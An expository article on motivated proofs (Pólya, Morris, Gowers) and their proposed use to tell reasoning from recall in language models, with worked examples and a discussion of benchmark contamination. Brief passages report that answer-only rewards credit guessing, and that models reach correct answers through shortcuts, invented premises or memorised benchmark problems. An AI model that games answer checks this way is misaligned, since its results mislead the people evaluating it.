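# Motivated proofs as a test of reasoning in language models

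## What a proof shows and what it leaves out

A motivated proof is a mathematical proof whose reader can tell what each step is for and where it could reasonably have come from. Most published proofs don't do this, because a proof only has to establish that its statement is true. George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote widely on problem solving, drew attention to the difference in 1949. In December 2024, a group of computer scientists and mathematicians proposed judging language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by whether they can write motivated proofs. A model may be able to repeat a famous proof that appeared many times in its training data without being able to explain how anyone could have found it.

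### One equation, solved three ways

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, illustrates the difference with a school equation, x² − 46x + 525 = 0.

One way to solve it is to announce that 21 and 25 work. Substituting 21 gives 441 − 966 + 525 = 0, and substituting 25 gives 625 − 1150 + 525 = 0. A quadratic equation has at most two solutions, so there are no others.

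A slightly better proof starts by rewriting the left side as (x − 23)² − 4, which anyone can confirm by expanding the bracket. The equation becomes (x − 23)² = 4, so x − 23 is either 2 or −2, and x is 25 or 21. This shows where the solutions come from, but not how to find the 23 and the 4.

The solver can also start from the familiar form (x + a)² = b. Equations of this form are easy to solve by taking square roots, so it is worth trying to rewrite this equation that way. Expanding and rearranging gives x² + 2ax + a² − b = 0, which matches the original equation if 2a = −46 and a² − b = 525. Hence a = −23 and b = 529 − 525 = 4, so x = 23 ± 2.

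A teacher marking only for correctness would have to give each version full marks, but only the derivation through (x + a)² = b shows where the numbers come from. A student who follows it can go on to solve x² − 10x + 21 = 0, which they couldn't learn to do from reading only that 21 and 25 work.

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows from definitions, assumptions or something already proved. It doesn't have to show how the writer found those steps, and a conventional proof leaves this out. The omission is greatest in proofs that something exists. To prove that some number satisfies the equation above, the writer only has to name one and check it. Mathematicians call the named object a witness, and here the witness is 21. The proof is equally valid whether the writer calculated the witness, guessed it or copied it from a book. In research, the witness may be a peculiar set or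 an auxiliary sequence, and the check may run for pages. Gowers calls a step that appears from nowhere and then turns out to work a "rabbit out of a hat".

Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, describes a motivated proof as a presentation that "makes transparent where the ideas come from". This definition concerns how a proof is presented. The bare identity and the full derivation rest on the same algebra, but the derivation shows the reader more of it. The philosopher Morris (2020), in *Motivated proofs*, requires that mathematicians be able to identify both the task of each step and a reasonable origin for it.

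### Why published proofs leave the search out

*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), which contains the proposal, points to incentives as a reason proofs omit their motivation. The mathematical literature has historically accepted proofs for being correct, whether or not they explain where their steps come from, and page limits in journals push authors to condense. An author can save half a page by cutting the paragraph on how the key definition came about, without hurting the paper's chances with the referee.

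Many mathematicians think papers should leave out much of the work that led to their results. Robert Dawson, in an editorial for the Canadian Mathematical Society's *Notes*, defends the practice for the sake of busy colleagues, some of whom can spare fifteen minutes to skim a paper for its highlights. Dawson would have authors omit, among other things, the experiments that suggested the conjecture, the afternoon spent proving an old result another way, and the clumsy definition that preceded the elegant one.

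Such cuts often do no harm. Gowers grants in a September 2025 blog post, *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, that the missing thoughts may be standard ones that the intended audience can supply. The cuts cause trouble in longer and harder proofs, where the reader has to absorb definitions and lemmas (auxiliary results) whose use becomes clear only much later. Pólya imagined a reader's complaint about one such step: "It pops up from nowhere. It looks so arbitrary." Mathematicians make similar complaints in print. Morris's collection of remarks includes one about a proof whose integral formulas "have no apparent motivation".

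Dawson argues well against publishing a diary of the research, but the argument is weaker against motivating a proof, which requires far less detail. For example, the derivation of the quadratic's solutions leaves out every false start and is only a few lines longer than simply announcing them. Still, even a willing author may struggle to say where a step came from. Gowers compares the memory of an idea's origin to the memory of a dream, which fades within seconds of waking.

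### Learning from text, recall and contamination

Language models also learn from this literature. A language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable connection strengths called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the predictions it gets wrong. Any ability the model has to work with quadratic equations at this stage comes from text, because nobody programs in the rules of algebra.

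Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs. In mathematics, the reward can be 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if not. This kind of training has helped produce reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model gets the same reward for guessing 21 as for deriving it.

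Gowers suspects that the style of the literature teaches models a habit he calls guess and check, in which they propose a witness, test it, and propose another if it fails. Papers make it look as though mathematicians work this way, because they omit the failed guesses and what the author learned from each one. He had noticed that when models couldn't find a proof, they often imitated a typical paper, with rabbits and incorrect arguments that the rabbits worked. He also expected the habit to hold models back on research problems, but the AI proofs of 2026 have overtaken that forecast.

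A second difficulty with learning from text is that the training data may already contain the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. Here, recall means producing a proof because that proof, or a similar one, was in the training data. Contamination matters most for benchmarks, the fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models, because a published benchmark soon spreads across the web.

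*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that some models had memorized problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems. The researchers cut each problem off partway and had models continue the text. Given the fragment "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Mathematical skill isn't enough to deduce that question from its opening words. Given the first 60% of each problem, the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of them and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from another developer, completed 3.8%. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero.

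*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) later audited this test and found that it raises false alarms when only a few words remain, since a short ending is often easy to predict. But with 60% of the problem given and an exact match required, it raised no false alarms on 60 recent contest problems, so the Qwen result still holds. The test is less informative when it finds no recall. Two models that DeepSeek had built on Qwen2.5-Math models showed almost no verbatim recall, but they may have kept whatever advantage the leaked problems gave.

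A model can also reproduce a textbook proof from memory with new wording and new letters for the variables, and a search for matching text will find nothing. For several well-known models, the only screening of training data that Frieder and colleagues found was a search for overlapping runs of words, which they say is not always enough for mathematics.

### Marking a model's proof

The easiest way to test a model is to set problems with a single answer, usually a number, and have a program compare the model's answer with the right one. This doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of automated proof grading, notes that advanced models often reach correct answers through shortcuts or invented premises. Checking answers also can't distinguish the three solutions of Gowers's quadratic, since they all end in the same two numbers.

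Formal checking is much stricter. The model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program verifies that every step follows from what came before. *FormalProofBench* (2026), a private benchmark at advanced undergraduate and graduate level, uses this method and marks each proof only as a pass or a fail. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind. Once they have done so, there is little room for dispute about whether the proof is correct.

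A proof can be verified and still be obscure. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the model Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and came without a conventional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A human reader has almost no way to see where the steps came from.

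A person or a language model has to grade a proof written in ordinary language. Expert graders are slow and expensive, and they can miss subtle errors. Language models used as graders, called judge models, are fast and cheap, but they tend to favour longer answers and answers in their own style. Either kind of grader could assess motivation, but they have nearly always assessed correctness, as Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*. Their benchmark, ProofRank, does compare correct proofs on other qualities, such as conciseness and the amount of calculation, but none of its five measures concerns where a step comes from.

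### What a correct proof is evidence of

Cantor's theorem states that any set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members. Its proof is short and appears in many textbooks and lecture notes, so a model could recite it flawlessly without being able to reason its way to it.

As a hypothetical example, if a reasoning model proved Cantor's theorem 99 times in 100 and a reciting model 95 times, a correct proof would multiply the odds in favour of reasoning by only 99/95, or about 1.04. If the success rates on an unfamiliar theorem were 60% and 5%, a correct proof would multiply the odds by 12. The proof of Cantor's theorem therefore doesn't count against the model, but it is almost no help in distinguishing the two explanations. AI proofs of problems that were open until 2026 are better evidence of reasoning, because there was no finished proof to recite.

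Reasoning and reciting overlap. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (2025) likens the way models acquire proof skills, through exposure to many similar proofs, to learning by drill. Human mathematicians also learn by drill. Most people who complete the square are recalling a technique they were taught, and nobody holds that against them. A test should therefore determine whether the model combined familiar techniques to reach the proof or recalled the whole proof.

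### The proposal of December 2024

Frieder and colleagues suggest judging models' proofs on motivation as well as correctness. They argue that a motivated proof is more useful because it teaches the reader how to find similar results. They also conjecture that a model able to write such proofs will handle new problems better, for two reasons. First, most of the literature is not fully motivated, so a model that recognises this is less likely to repeat its training data blindly. Second, a ban on unexplained witnesses limits how far a model can get by trying vast numbers of candidates, so success depends more on reasoning and less on computing power. They tested the idea on two models and five elementary theorems, and they call the trial preliminary. For the longer term, they recommend collecting theorems with both motivated and unmotivated proofs and testing whether models can tell the two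 apart. Once models can do so reliably, researchers could design a way to score the motivated proofs that models write.

A test based on motivated proofs would separate reasoning from recall only if an account of where a step came from is harder to recite than the step itself, and if graders can tell a real account from a plausible imitation. No large benchmark of such proofs appears to exist yet, so there is little direct evidence on either point.

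## The task and the origin of a step

Graders need to agree on what an account of where a step came from should contain before they can judge one. The standard example comes from Pólya's 1949 paper "With, or Without, Motivation?", in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. Pólya took a short, correct proof that he had found in the 1920s, imagined what a dissatisfied reader would say about it, and rebuilt a line of reasoning that could have led to the proof.

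### Pólya's proof of Carleman's inequality

The Swedish mathematician Torsten Carleman discovered the inequality in the early 1920s. Take a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … of numbers that are zero or positive, but not all zero, and suppose their sum is finite. For each n, let Gₙ be the geometric mean of the first n terms, which is the nth root of their product:

Gₙ = ⁿ√(a₁a₂…aₙ)

Carleman's inequality states that these geometric means add up to less than e times the original sum, where e is the constant 2.718…:

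G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … < e(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

For the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, the terms add up to 1 and the geometric means to about 1.71.

The main tool in the proof is the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality. The geometric mean of nonnegative numbers is never larger than their arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, and the two means are equal only if all the numbers are equal. For example, 2 and 8 have a geometric mean of 4 and an arithmetic mean of 5.

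Pólya's proof opens with a definition. Let c₁, c₂, c₃, … be the numbers for which

c₁c₂…cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ

for every n. Dividing this equation by the corresponding one for n − 1 gives cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ/nⁿ⁻¹, so the sequence begins 2, 4.5, 7.11. The rest goes as follows.

1. The nth root of c₁c₂…cₙ is n + 1. Multiplying each term by its c therefore makes the geometric mean of the first n terms n + 1 times as large, and so Gₙ = ⁿ√(a₁c₁ · a₂c₂ ⋯ aₙcₙ)/(n + 1).
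2. By the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, Gₙ ≤ (a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + aₙcₙ)/(n(n + 1)).
3. Add these inequalities for all n and collect everything that multiplies a particular aₖ. The total is cₖ times the sum 1/(k(k + 1)) + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) + …. Each fraction 1/(n(n + 1)) equals 1/n − 1/(n + 1), so neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is 1/k.
4. The geometric means therefore add up to at most the sum of all the aₖcₖ/k. Since cₖ/k = (1 + 1/k)ᵏ, which is less than e for every k, the inequality follows.

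A reader can check every line and still have no idea why anyone would begin with (n + 1)ⁿ. Pólya gave his imaginary reader several complaints about this definition. In some, the reader can't see how it brings the proof closer to its goal. In another, the reader says, "I wish to learn how to do problems by myself."

### How someone could have found it

Pólya's reconstruction starts with an easier problem, showing only that the geometric means have a finite sum whenever the original terms do. The natural first attempt is to apply the arithmetic-geometric mean inequality directly, which gives Gₙ ≤ (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n. Adding these bounds and collecting the terms as before gives aₖ the coefficient 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 2) + …. This series grows without limit, so the bound is infinite and the attempt fails.

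It fails because the terms are too unequal. If a series has a finite sum, its terms must shrink towards zero, so a long stretch of them contains some that are far larger than others, which makes the inequality very loose. The first 20 terms of the sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … have a geometric mean of about 0.0007 and an arithmetic mean of 0.05, about 70 times as large.

Steele (2004), in *The Cauchy Schwarz Master Class*, a textbook on inequalities, draws a general rule of thumb from such cases: try to use an inequality where its two sides are equal or nearly so. Here, that means finding a way to apply it to terms that are closer together. Since the terms themselves are given, the only option is to multiply each aₖ by some "fudge factor" cₖ and to divide the effect out again afterwards. Write Rₙ for the geometric mean of the first n multipliers. Repeating the calculation with the multipliers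 in place, the total multiplying aₖ becomes

cₖ × (1/(kRₖ) + 1/((k + 1)Rₖ₊₁) + …)

and the proof will succeed if these totals stay below some fixed number for every k. With all the multipliers equal to 1, they are infinite, which is the failed attempt again.

Morris stops the reconstruction here because the choice of particular multipliers is more technical. The reconstruction so far explains why the proof needs multipliers, but not why it needs these particular ones.

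It helps to look at the sequence that puts the most strain on the inequality, which is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …. Its sum is infinite, but only just. Cut off after enough terms, it brings the ratio between the two sides of Carleman's inequality as close to 1 as anyone likes. Multiplying the kth term by k makes all these terms equal, so the obvious multipliers to try are 1, 2, 3, and so on. Then Rₙ is the nth root of 1 × 2 × … × n, which is always greater than (n + 1)/e. Putting this into the total for aₖ gives less than

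k × e × (1/(k(k + 1)) + 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)) + …) = k × e × 1/k = e

and the inequality is proved. Johansson, Persson and Wedestig (2003), in *Carleman's Inequality*, give a proof that uses these multipliers, which the English mathematician G. H. Hardy credited to a colleague named Knopp.

The only untidy part is the estimate for the nth root of 1 × 2 × … × n. If Rₙ were exactly n + 1, the fractions would cancel without any estimate. The solver is free to choose the multipliers, and so can require this. Requiring Rₙ = n + 1 for every n means setting c₁c₂…cₙ = (n + 1)ⁿ, which is the mysterious first line of Pólya's proof. The multipliers are then cₙ = n(1 + 1/n)ⁿ, which lie between 2n and en, so they grow at the same rate as 1, 2, 3, …. The extra factor between 2 and e does no harm, since doubling every multiplier would double both cₖ and every Rₙ and leave the total unchanged.

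Steele reaches the same choice more quickly by looking only at the sum to be calculated. Mathematicians can find exact values for the tails of very few infinite series, nearly always because neighbouring terms cancel. The simplest such series has terms 1/(n(n + 1)), so it makes sense to choose the multipliers that produce it.

Someone who knows what the multipliers are for can also try others. For example, *On some convergences to the constant e and improvements of Carlemans' inequality* (2013) first proves a bound for arbitrary multipliers, then uses Pólya's as a special case to obtain a sharper version of the inequality.

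### A definition relative to a reader

Pólya called a step appropriate if it brings the proof nearer to its goal, and he treated all of his reader's complaints as complaints about appropriateness. He didn't define motivation. In a 2015 conference abstract, Morris added a separate requirement, that the reader should recognise where the steps come from. The multipliers show why it is worth distinguishing a step's task from its origin. Their task is to make the terms more equal, and their origin is a failed attempt and a rule of thumb about inequalities. A marginal note that "this evens out the terms" would give a reader the task but wouldn't explain where the formula for cₙ comes from.

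Morris's full definition depends on what she calls a context. A proof is motivated for a given context if and only if a typical reader with only that context can work out both the task and a reasonable origin of every step. A task may be purely logical, such as applying a rule of inference, but it may also be to introduce useful notation, simplify an expression or adjust a tool so that it works, as the multipliers do. Some steps originate in the proof technique. Mathematical induction, for example, proves a statement for one number and then shows that if it holds for any number, it holds for the next, so the technique determines what to assume after the starting case. Other steps come from a rule of thumb or a long chain of informal reasoning.

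The context is the reader's mathematical toolkit: the definitions, theorems, proofs, techniques and rules of thumb they have available. Each tool has a range of application, within which the reader can use it reliably. Someone with a narrow range for quadratics can handle them only when told that the problem involves them. Someone with a medium range recognises a quadratic without being told, if it looks like the ones in school textbooks. Someone with a wide range recognises a quadratic even when it is written in an unfamiliar form.

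Morris also assumes that readers can make only a limited effort. A typical reader will fail to connect a step with the right tool if the connection is too difficult or if there are too many to make in a row. Without this limit, a reader could reconstruct the origin of almost any step from a modest toolkit, and nearly every correct proof would count as motivated.

The same text can therefore be motivated for a specialist and unmotivated for a student, although the definition covers only contexts in which a typical reader can verify that the proof is correct. The definition also concerns the proof as written, regardless of how the author found it, so a motivated proof remains motivated if somebody copies it out.

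The idea that a step needs a reason relative to what is already known is older than Pólya's paper. As Morris notes, Saunders Mac Lane argued in 1935 that a reason for a step must show why to take it, given the theorem to be proved, the steps taken so far and the theorems available.

### The choice of α in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the absolute value of the inner product ⟨x, y⟩ of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, ‖x‖‖y‖. For ordinary vectors given by coordinates, ⟨x, y⟩ is found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, and the length ‖x‖ is the square root of ⟨x, x⟩.

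The proof that Morris examines deals first with the easy case in which one vector is a multiple of the other, where the two sides are equal. In every other case, the vector y − αx is never zero, whatever number α is, so its squared length is positive:

0 < ⟨y, y⟩ − 2α⟨x, y⟩ + α²⟨x, x⟩

The proof then sets α = ⟨x, y⟩/⟨x, x⟩. Substituting this value and rearranging gives ⟨x, y⟩² < ⟨x, x⟩⟨y, y⟩, and taking square roots completes the argument.

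The value of α appears without explanation, but it has both a task and an origin. It minimizes the right-hand side, which is a quadratic in α, as the reader can confirm by completing the square. We want the minimum because of the same rule of thumb that led to Pólya's multipliers. The inequality holds for every α, but it is most informative where its two sides are closest.

For x = (1, 0) and y = (3, 4), ⟨x, y⟩ = 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5. Choosing α = 1 gives 0 < 20, which rearranges to 3 < 13. The proof uses α = 3, which gives 3 < 5. Both inequalities are true, but only 3 < 5 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for these vectors.

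Morris then describes an intermediate reader, who knows the definitions and can complete the square, but has only a medium range for quadratics and has never met the rule of thumb about inequalities. A typical reader of this kind can check the proof but can't identify the task of the step, because the quadratic looks unfamiliar. Its variable is α instead of x, its coefficients are inner products written after the variable, and its terms are in the reverse of the usual order. The reader can't identify the step's origin either, because it depends on that rule of thumb.

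The writer can repair the proof with two short remarks. The first is that the expression is a quadratic in α, which the reader knows how to work with. The second is that an inequality gives the most information where it is sharpest, a rule the reader can also use on other problems.

### A rescaling whose purpose is clear but whose source isn't

The general arithmetic-geometric mean inequality allows some numbers to count for more than others. Given nonnegative numbers a₁, …, aₙ and nonnegative weights p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, let A be the weighted average p₁a₁ + … + pₙaₙ and G the weighted geometric mean, which is the product of each aₖ raised to the power pₖ. The theorem is that G ≤ A.

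The proof in Morris's second case study rests on the fact that x ≤ eˣ⁻¹ for every number x. It begins by dividing every aₖ by A. It then applies the fact to each aₖ/A, raises both sides to the power pₖ and multiplies the results, which gives G/A on the left. On the right, the exponents add to 1 − 1 = 0, so the product is e⁰, or 1. Hence G/A ≤ 1, and the theorem follows.

The task of dividing by A is easy to see, since it rescales the numbers so that their weighted average is 1. It is harder to see why anyone would want an average of 1. If the solver applies the fact to the original numbers instead, the result is G ≤ eᴬ⁻¹. Applying the same fact to A gives A ≤ eᴬ⁻¹. Both means now have the same upper bound, which seems useless for comparing them. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 8 with equal weights, the means are 4 and 5 and the bound is e⁴, or about 55.

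The next step comes from noticing that eᴬ⁻¹ equals A when A = 1, so in that case G ≤ eᴬ⁻¹ gives G ≤ A. Dividing each number by A reduces every other case to this one, because it makes the average 1. For example, 2 and 8 have an average of 5, so they become 0.4 and 1.6, whose average is 1 and whose geometric mean is 0.8.

Here Morris gives the reader a more helpful toolkit, which includes the advice to prove a special case and then reduce the general case to it, but the reader still can't find the origin of the step. Without a hint from the proof, they would have to obtain both bounds, notice that one becomes an equality when A = 1, recognise that this proves a special case, and only then think of rescaling. They would also have to continue past what looks like a dead end. The rescaling fails because the reader has too much to do, whereas the choice of α failed mainly because the reader lacked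 a tool or couldn't recognise where it applied.

A remark or two isn't enough to repair this, so the writer has to sketch the discovery before giving the proof, as Steele does.

Morris reached these judgments by analysing the proofs and imagining how readers would respond. They are plausible, but real students might find the quadratic more easily than she expects or miss the purpose of the rescaling.

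### Writing for a reader with limited effort

The advice to writers follows from the ways a step can fail. A writer should supply tools that the intended reader lacks, point out where familiar tools apply in unfamiliar places, and break up long chains of reasoning with prompts. They should also leave out whatever the reader doesn't yet need, because irrelevant detail also uses up the reader's effort.

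Morris illustrates this last point with Wilson's theorem, which states that if p is a prime number, then (p − 1)! + 1 is divisible by p. For p = 5, this is 24 + 1 = 25. The first proof, by Lagrange, uses the product (x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + p − 1). One way to begin is to multiply it out, name all its coefficients and carry them through every line. Another is to call the whole product L(x) and note that (x + p)L(x) = (x + 1)L(x + 1), since both sides equal (x + 1)(x + 2)…(x + p). The reasoning is the same, but the second version is far easier to follow, and the coefficients don't need names until the proof uses them.

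Splitting a long proof into lemmas helps the reader find the task of a puzzling step, because a step inside the proof of a lemma is probably there to help prove that lemma. An outline at the beginning has a similar effect. This kind of rewriting can be slow. In one historical case that Morris studied with the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, mathematicians took around 100 years to arrive at the better presentation. Some proofs may not be motivated relative to any existing context.

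### From an origin to a new theorem

Knowing where a step came from can also lead to new results. Every odd number is the difference of two squares, and the conventional proof takes one line. Any odd number can be written as 2k + 1, which equals (k + 1)² − k². The proof doesn't show how to find k + 1 and k.

To find them, we start with what the theorem requires, which is a pair of whole numbers x and y such that x² − y² = 2k + 1. The left side factors as (x − y)(x + y), and the right side has the obvious factorisation 1 × (2k + 1). So we guess that x − y = 1 and x + y = 2k + 1. Solving these equations gives x = k + 1 and y = k.

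Morris points out that the word "guess" is a clue. It is natural to ask when the solver wouldn't have to guess. This happens when 2k + 1 is prime, because its only factors are then 1 and itself, so there is only one solution. This proves a new theorem, that every odd prime is the difference of two squares in exactly one way. The number 15 isn't prime, and its two factorisations give two solutions, 8² − 7² from 1 × 15 and 4² − 1² from 3 × 5.

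Adding the two equations also shows that the factors must have an even sum, so both are odd or both are even. This rules out 6, which factors only as 1 × 6 and 2 × 3, while 8 = 2 × 4 gives 3² − 1². The one-line proof is just as valid but includes none of this.

An unmotivated proof can also inspire new results, because some of its steps may be clear even if others aren't. The example is simple and was chosen to make the point, but it supports a claim by the mathematician Yehuda Rav, whom Morris quotes, that mathematicians study proofs for methods they can reuse and develop, much as scientists study experimental procedures. For that purpose, they need to know when a method is worth trying as well as how it works.

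### Explanation, beauty and history

Mathematicians value other qualities that are easy to confuse with motivation, and the closest is perhaps explanatory power. The philosopher D'Alessandro notes that mathematicians distinguish proofs that explain their results from proofs that only prove them. A motivated proof shows why someone would take each step, which is different from showing why the theorem is true, as an explanatory proof does.

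We can decide whether a proof's steps are motivated without deciding whether the proof explains its theorem. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. To prove this by induction, we check that it holds for n = 1 and then add the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n², which gives (n + 1)². Anyone who has learned induction can see what each step is for and where it came from. Yet philosophers disagree about whether such a proof explains anything. Philip Kitcher thought that proofs by induction explain their theorems, while Marc Lange has argued that they generally don't.

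Morris offers a more formal comparison, drawing on her earlier examples of motivated proofs that fail two philosophical tests for explanation. In Mark Steiner's theory, an explanatory proof depends on a characterizing property and can be generalised. In Kitcher's, it belongs to the system of proofs that best unifies a body of mathematics. The comparison depends on the soundness of these theories, and *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof*, also by D'Alessandro, reports that Steiner's is no longer popular. A better reason for keeping motivation and explanation separate is that theories of explanation usually allow a proof to explain a theorem even if no one notices, whereas the definition of a motivated proof requires that a typical reader be able to recognise the task and origin of each step.

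Beauty is harder to separate from motivation, because the word is used in different senses. The philosopher Carlo Cellucci holds that a proof is beautiful if it provides understanding, by making clear how its parts fit together and why each is essential. Morris concludes that a motivated proof would usually be beautiful in this sense. In everyday use, though, mathematicians also admire brevity and surprise. Pólya's short proof of Carleman's inequality is widely admired, and Steele calls it elegant, although its first line is the classic example of an unmotivated step. A proof can also be transparent as a whole without being fully motivated, if a reader grasps its general plan but finds a few technical steps puzzling.

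An account of a step's origin doesn't have to be historically accurate. Carleman found his inequality while working on a class of functions called quasi-analytic, not by asking whether the geometric means have a finite sum. According to Johansson and colleagues, he proved it by taking the first k terms, requiring them to add up to 1, and using calculus to find the largest possible sum of their geometric means, which is always less than e. Apart from its strictness, the inequality also follows from an earlier one of Hardy's. Pólya pointed this out to Hardy, but Carleman seems not to have noticed it, even though he and Hardy were working together at the time. Pólya's reconstruction includes none of this history, and a reader learning how to choose multipliers doesn't need it.

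Pólya found the proof of the general arithmetic-geometric mean inequality, including the step that divides by A, in a dream. The dream isn't the step's origin in the required sense, because no reader could use it to find a similar step.

In his preface to *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics*, reproduced on the website Cut the Knot, Pólya wrote, "I cannot tell the true story how the discovery did happen." He promised instead "a likely story" that would include the motives and plausible inferences worth imitating.

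A likely story is also much shorter than a stream of consciousness. In *Mathematical Discovery*, Pólya presents what he calls case histories of solutions, which keep the essential steps and the reasons for them. His account of Carleman's inequality includes one failed attempt, because the way it fails points to the multipliers. A mathematician working on the problem for the first time would probably have a dozen other ideas that led nowhere. Reporting them all could make the proof less motivated, because readers would have to use their limited effort to sort the useful ideas from the rest.

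### Doubts about the definition

Morris calls a step partially motivated when the reader has a general idea of its task or origin but cannot fill in the details. For example, a reader may know why the proof of Carleman's inequality needs multipliers, but not why it needs these particular ones. The definition of a motivated proof, however, requires every step to be clear, so a proof with one obscure step in fifty fails it, as does a proof in which every step is obscure.

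Morris thinks that a step is puzzling unless its task and its origin are both clear, but she has no argument that clarity about both is sufficient, so she presents the definition as a conjecture. Pólya's multipliers may be a counterexample. Suppose a reader has only the shorter account of their origin, in which the solver picks them because they produce a series that is easy to sum. The reader then knows the task and a reasonable origin. But Carleman showed that e is the smallest constant for which his inequality holds, and it is still strange that a choice made for convenience should yield the best possible constant. The longer account removes the mystery by showing that the multipliers nearly equalise the terms of the sequence that comes closest to violating the inequality. One could reply that the puzzle concerns the proof's outcome and not any of its steps. Even so, two acceptable accounts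 of the same step can leave different amounts of puzzlement.

The relation between the two conditions is also partly unsettled. The rescaling has a clear task but an unclear origin. Morris suspects that the reverse can happen too, when a step arises naturally from earlier ones but its purpose becomes clear only later. She also suspects that knowing the task can sometimes reveal the origin. The shorter account of the multipliers seems to confirm this, since requiring the sum to be easy to calculate leads almost directly to the formula.

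The definition works step by step, so it doesn't capture some other uses of "motivated". Mathematicians describe some arguments as geometrically or physically motivated, and they may call a whole proof well motivated because it connects distant subjects or answers an interesting question.

The typical reader is perhaps the hardest part of the definition to apply. Two competent mathematicians could agree on the definition but disagree about whether an undergraduate would recognise a disguised quadratic. Morris accepts that some vagueness is unavoidable in a notion meant to cover so many kinds of step. Gowers's rival definition specifies which moves a proof may use, so it does not need a typical reader.

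## Proofs built only from permitted moves

Under Gowers's definition, a proof is motivated if someone could have generated it using only moves from a fixed list. A move is a permitted way of changing the current state of a problem, such as expanding a definition or combining two known facts. The list must be able to produce a wide range of proofs without allowing steps that introduce an idea with no explanation of how someone would find it. Anyone who accepts the list can then judge whether a proof is motivated by checking its moves.

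For Gowers's quadratic, stating that 21 and 25 are solutions isn't a permitted move, because neither number appears in the problem. The permitted moves include writing the equation as (x + a)² = b and solving for a and b.

### From a theorem prover to a definition

The definition grew out of attempts to program a computer to find proofs the way people do. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) described a program that solved elementary problems, mostly about metric spaces (sets with a notion of distance), and wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose. Gowers asked readers of his blog to comment on several answers before revealing that a program had written some of them, according to *Ganesalingam and Gowers on automated theorem-proving*.

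No algorithm can decide whether any given mathematical statement has a proof. Yet mathematicians regularly find long proofs, and they seem to try surprisingly few approaches that fail. In *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, Gowers asked what makes these proofs findable. He set up a research group in Cambridge in April 2022 to take this further. He discouraged programs from making large searches, even ones a computer could do easily, unless a human would have to search too. He also wanted a precise definition of a justified account of an idea, and warned that mathematicians agree about what a proof is but much less about what explains where an idea came from.

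The group hoped that a formal definition would let people set challenges of the form "find a motivated proof of this theorem". When someone formalizes a proof in Lean, the computer checks whether they have succeeded. A fixed list of moves might make it possible to check in a similar way whether a proof is motivated.

### States and moves

A solver in the middle of a hard problem has usually asked several questions and proved a few minor results. They may know that one question is a special case of another, or that a positive answer to one would give a counterexample to another. Gowers calls a formal record of all this a proof-discovery state. At any moment, the solver focuses on one question, which typically consists of some hypotheses and a target to deduce from them. A move takes the solver from one state to another.

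The simplest moves are logical. Suppose everything with property P also has property Q. If the solver knows that x has P, they can reason forwards and add the fact that x has Q. If they need to show that x has Q, they can reason backwards and aim to show that x has P instead. *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm* (2022), the group's early list of basic moves, begins with expanding a definition and then lists logical steps like these.

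Solvers also need to use theorems they already know. Suppose f(x) = e^(p(x)), where p is a polynomial, and the target is to find a number z with f(z) = 1. The function f is continuous, and the target looks like the conclusion of the intermediate value theorem, which says that a continuous function that is below 1 at one point and above 1 at another must equal 1 somewhere between them. The solver can therefore add the theorem to the hypotheses and look for two such points, which exist if p has odd degree, for example, but not for every polynomial. Gowers calls this move library extraction, and he permits it only when the theorem is obvious in the context. His rule of thumb is that a theorem is obvious if it is one of the first things ChatGPT suggests in response to a prompt that doesn't give away the answer. When he described this target to ChatGPT without mentioning that f was continuous,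 the intermediate value theorem was its second suggestion.

The strictest rules apply to witnesses. Lean accepts any witness that passes its check, but Gowers allows the solver to supply one only if it is an obvious choice. Obvious choices include expressions that already appear in the state and extreme cases, such as the smallest or largest member of a set, or the simplest example of its kind.

If none of these works, the solver can leave the witness as an unknown, called a metavariable, and start proving that it has the required property. The solver writes down each condition the proof needs the unknown to satisfy, and at the end looks for an object that meets them all, which should be easier than the original problem. Gowers (2026) points out in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that papers use this device mainly in simple situations, such as choosing a number small enough for later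 arguments to work.

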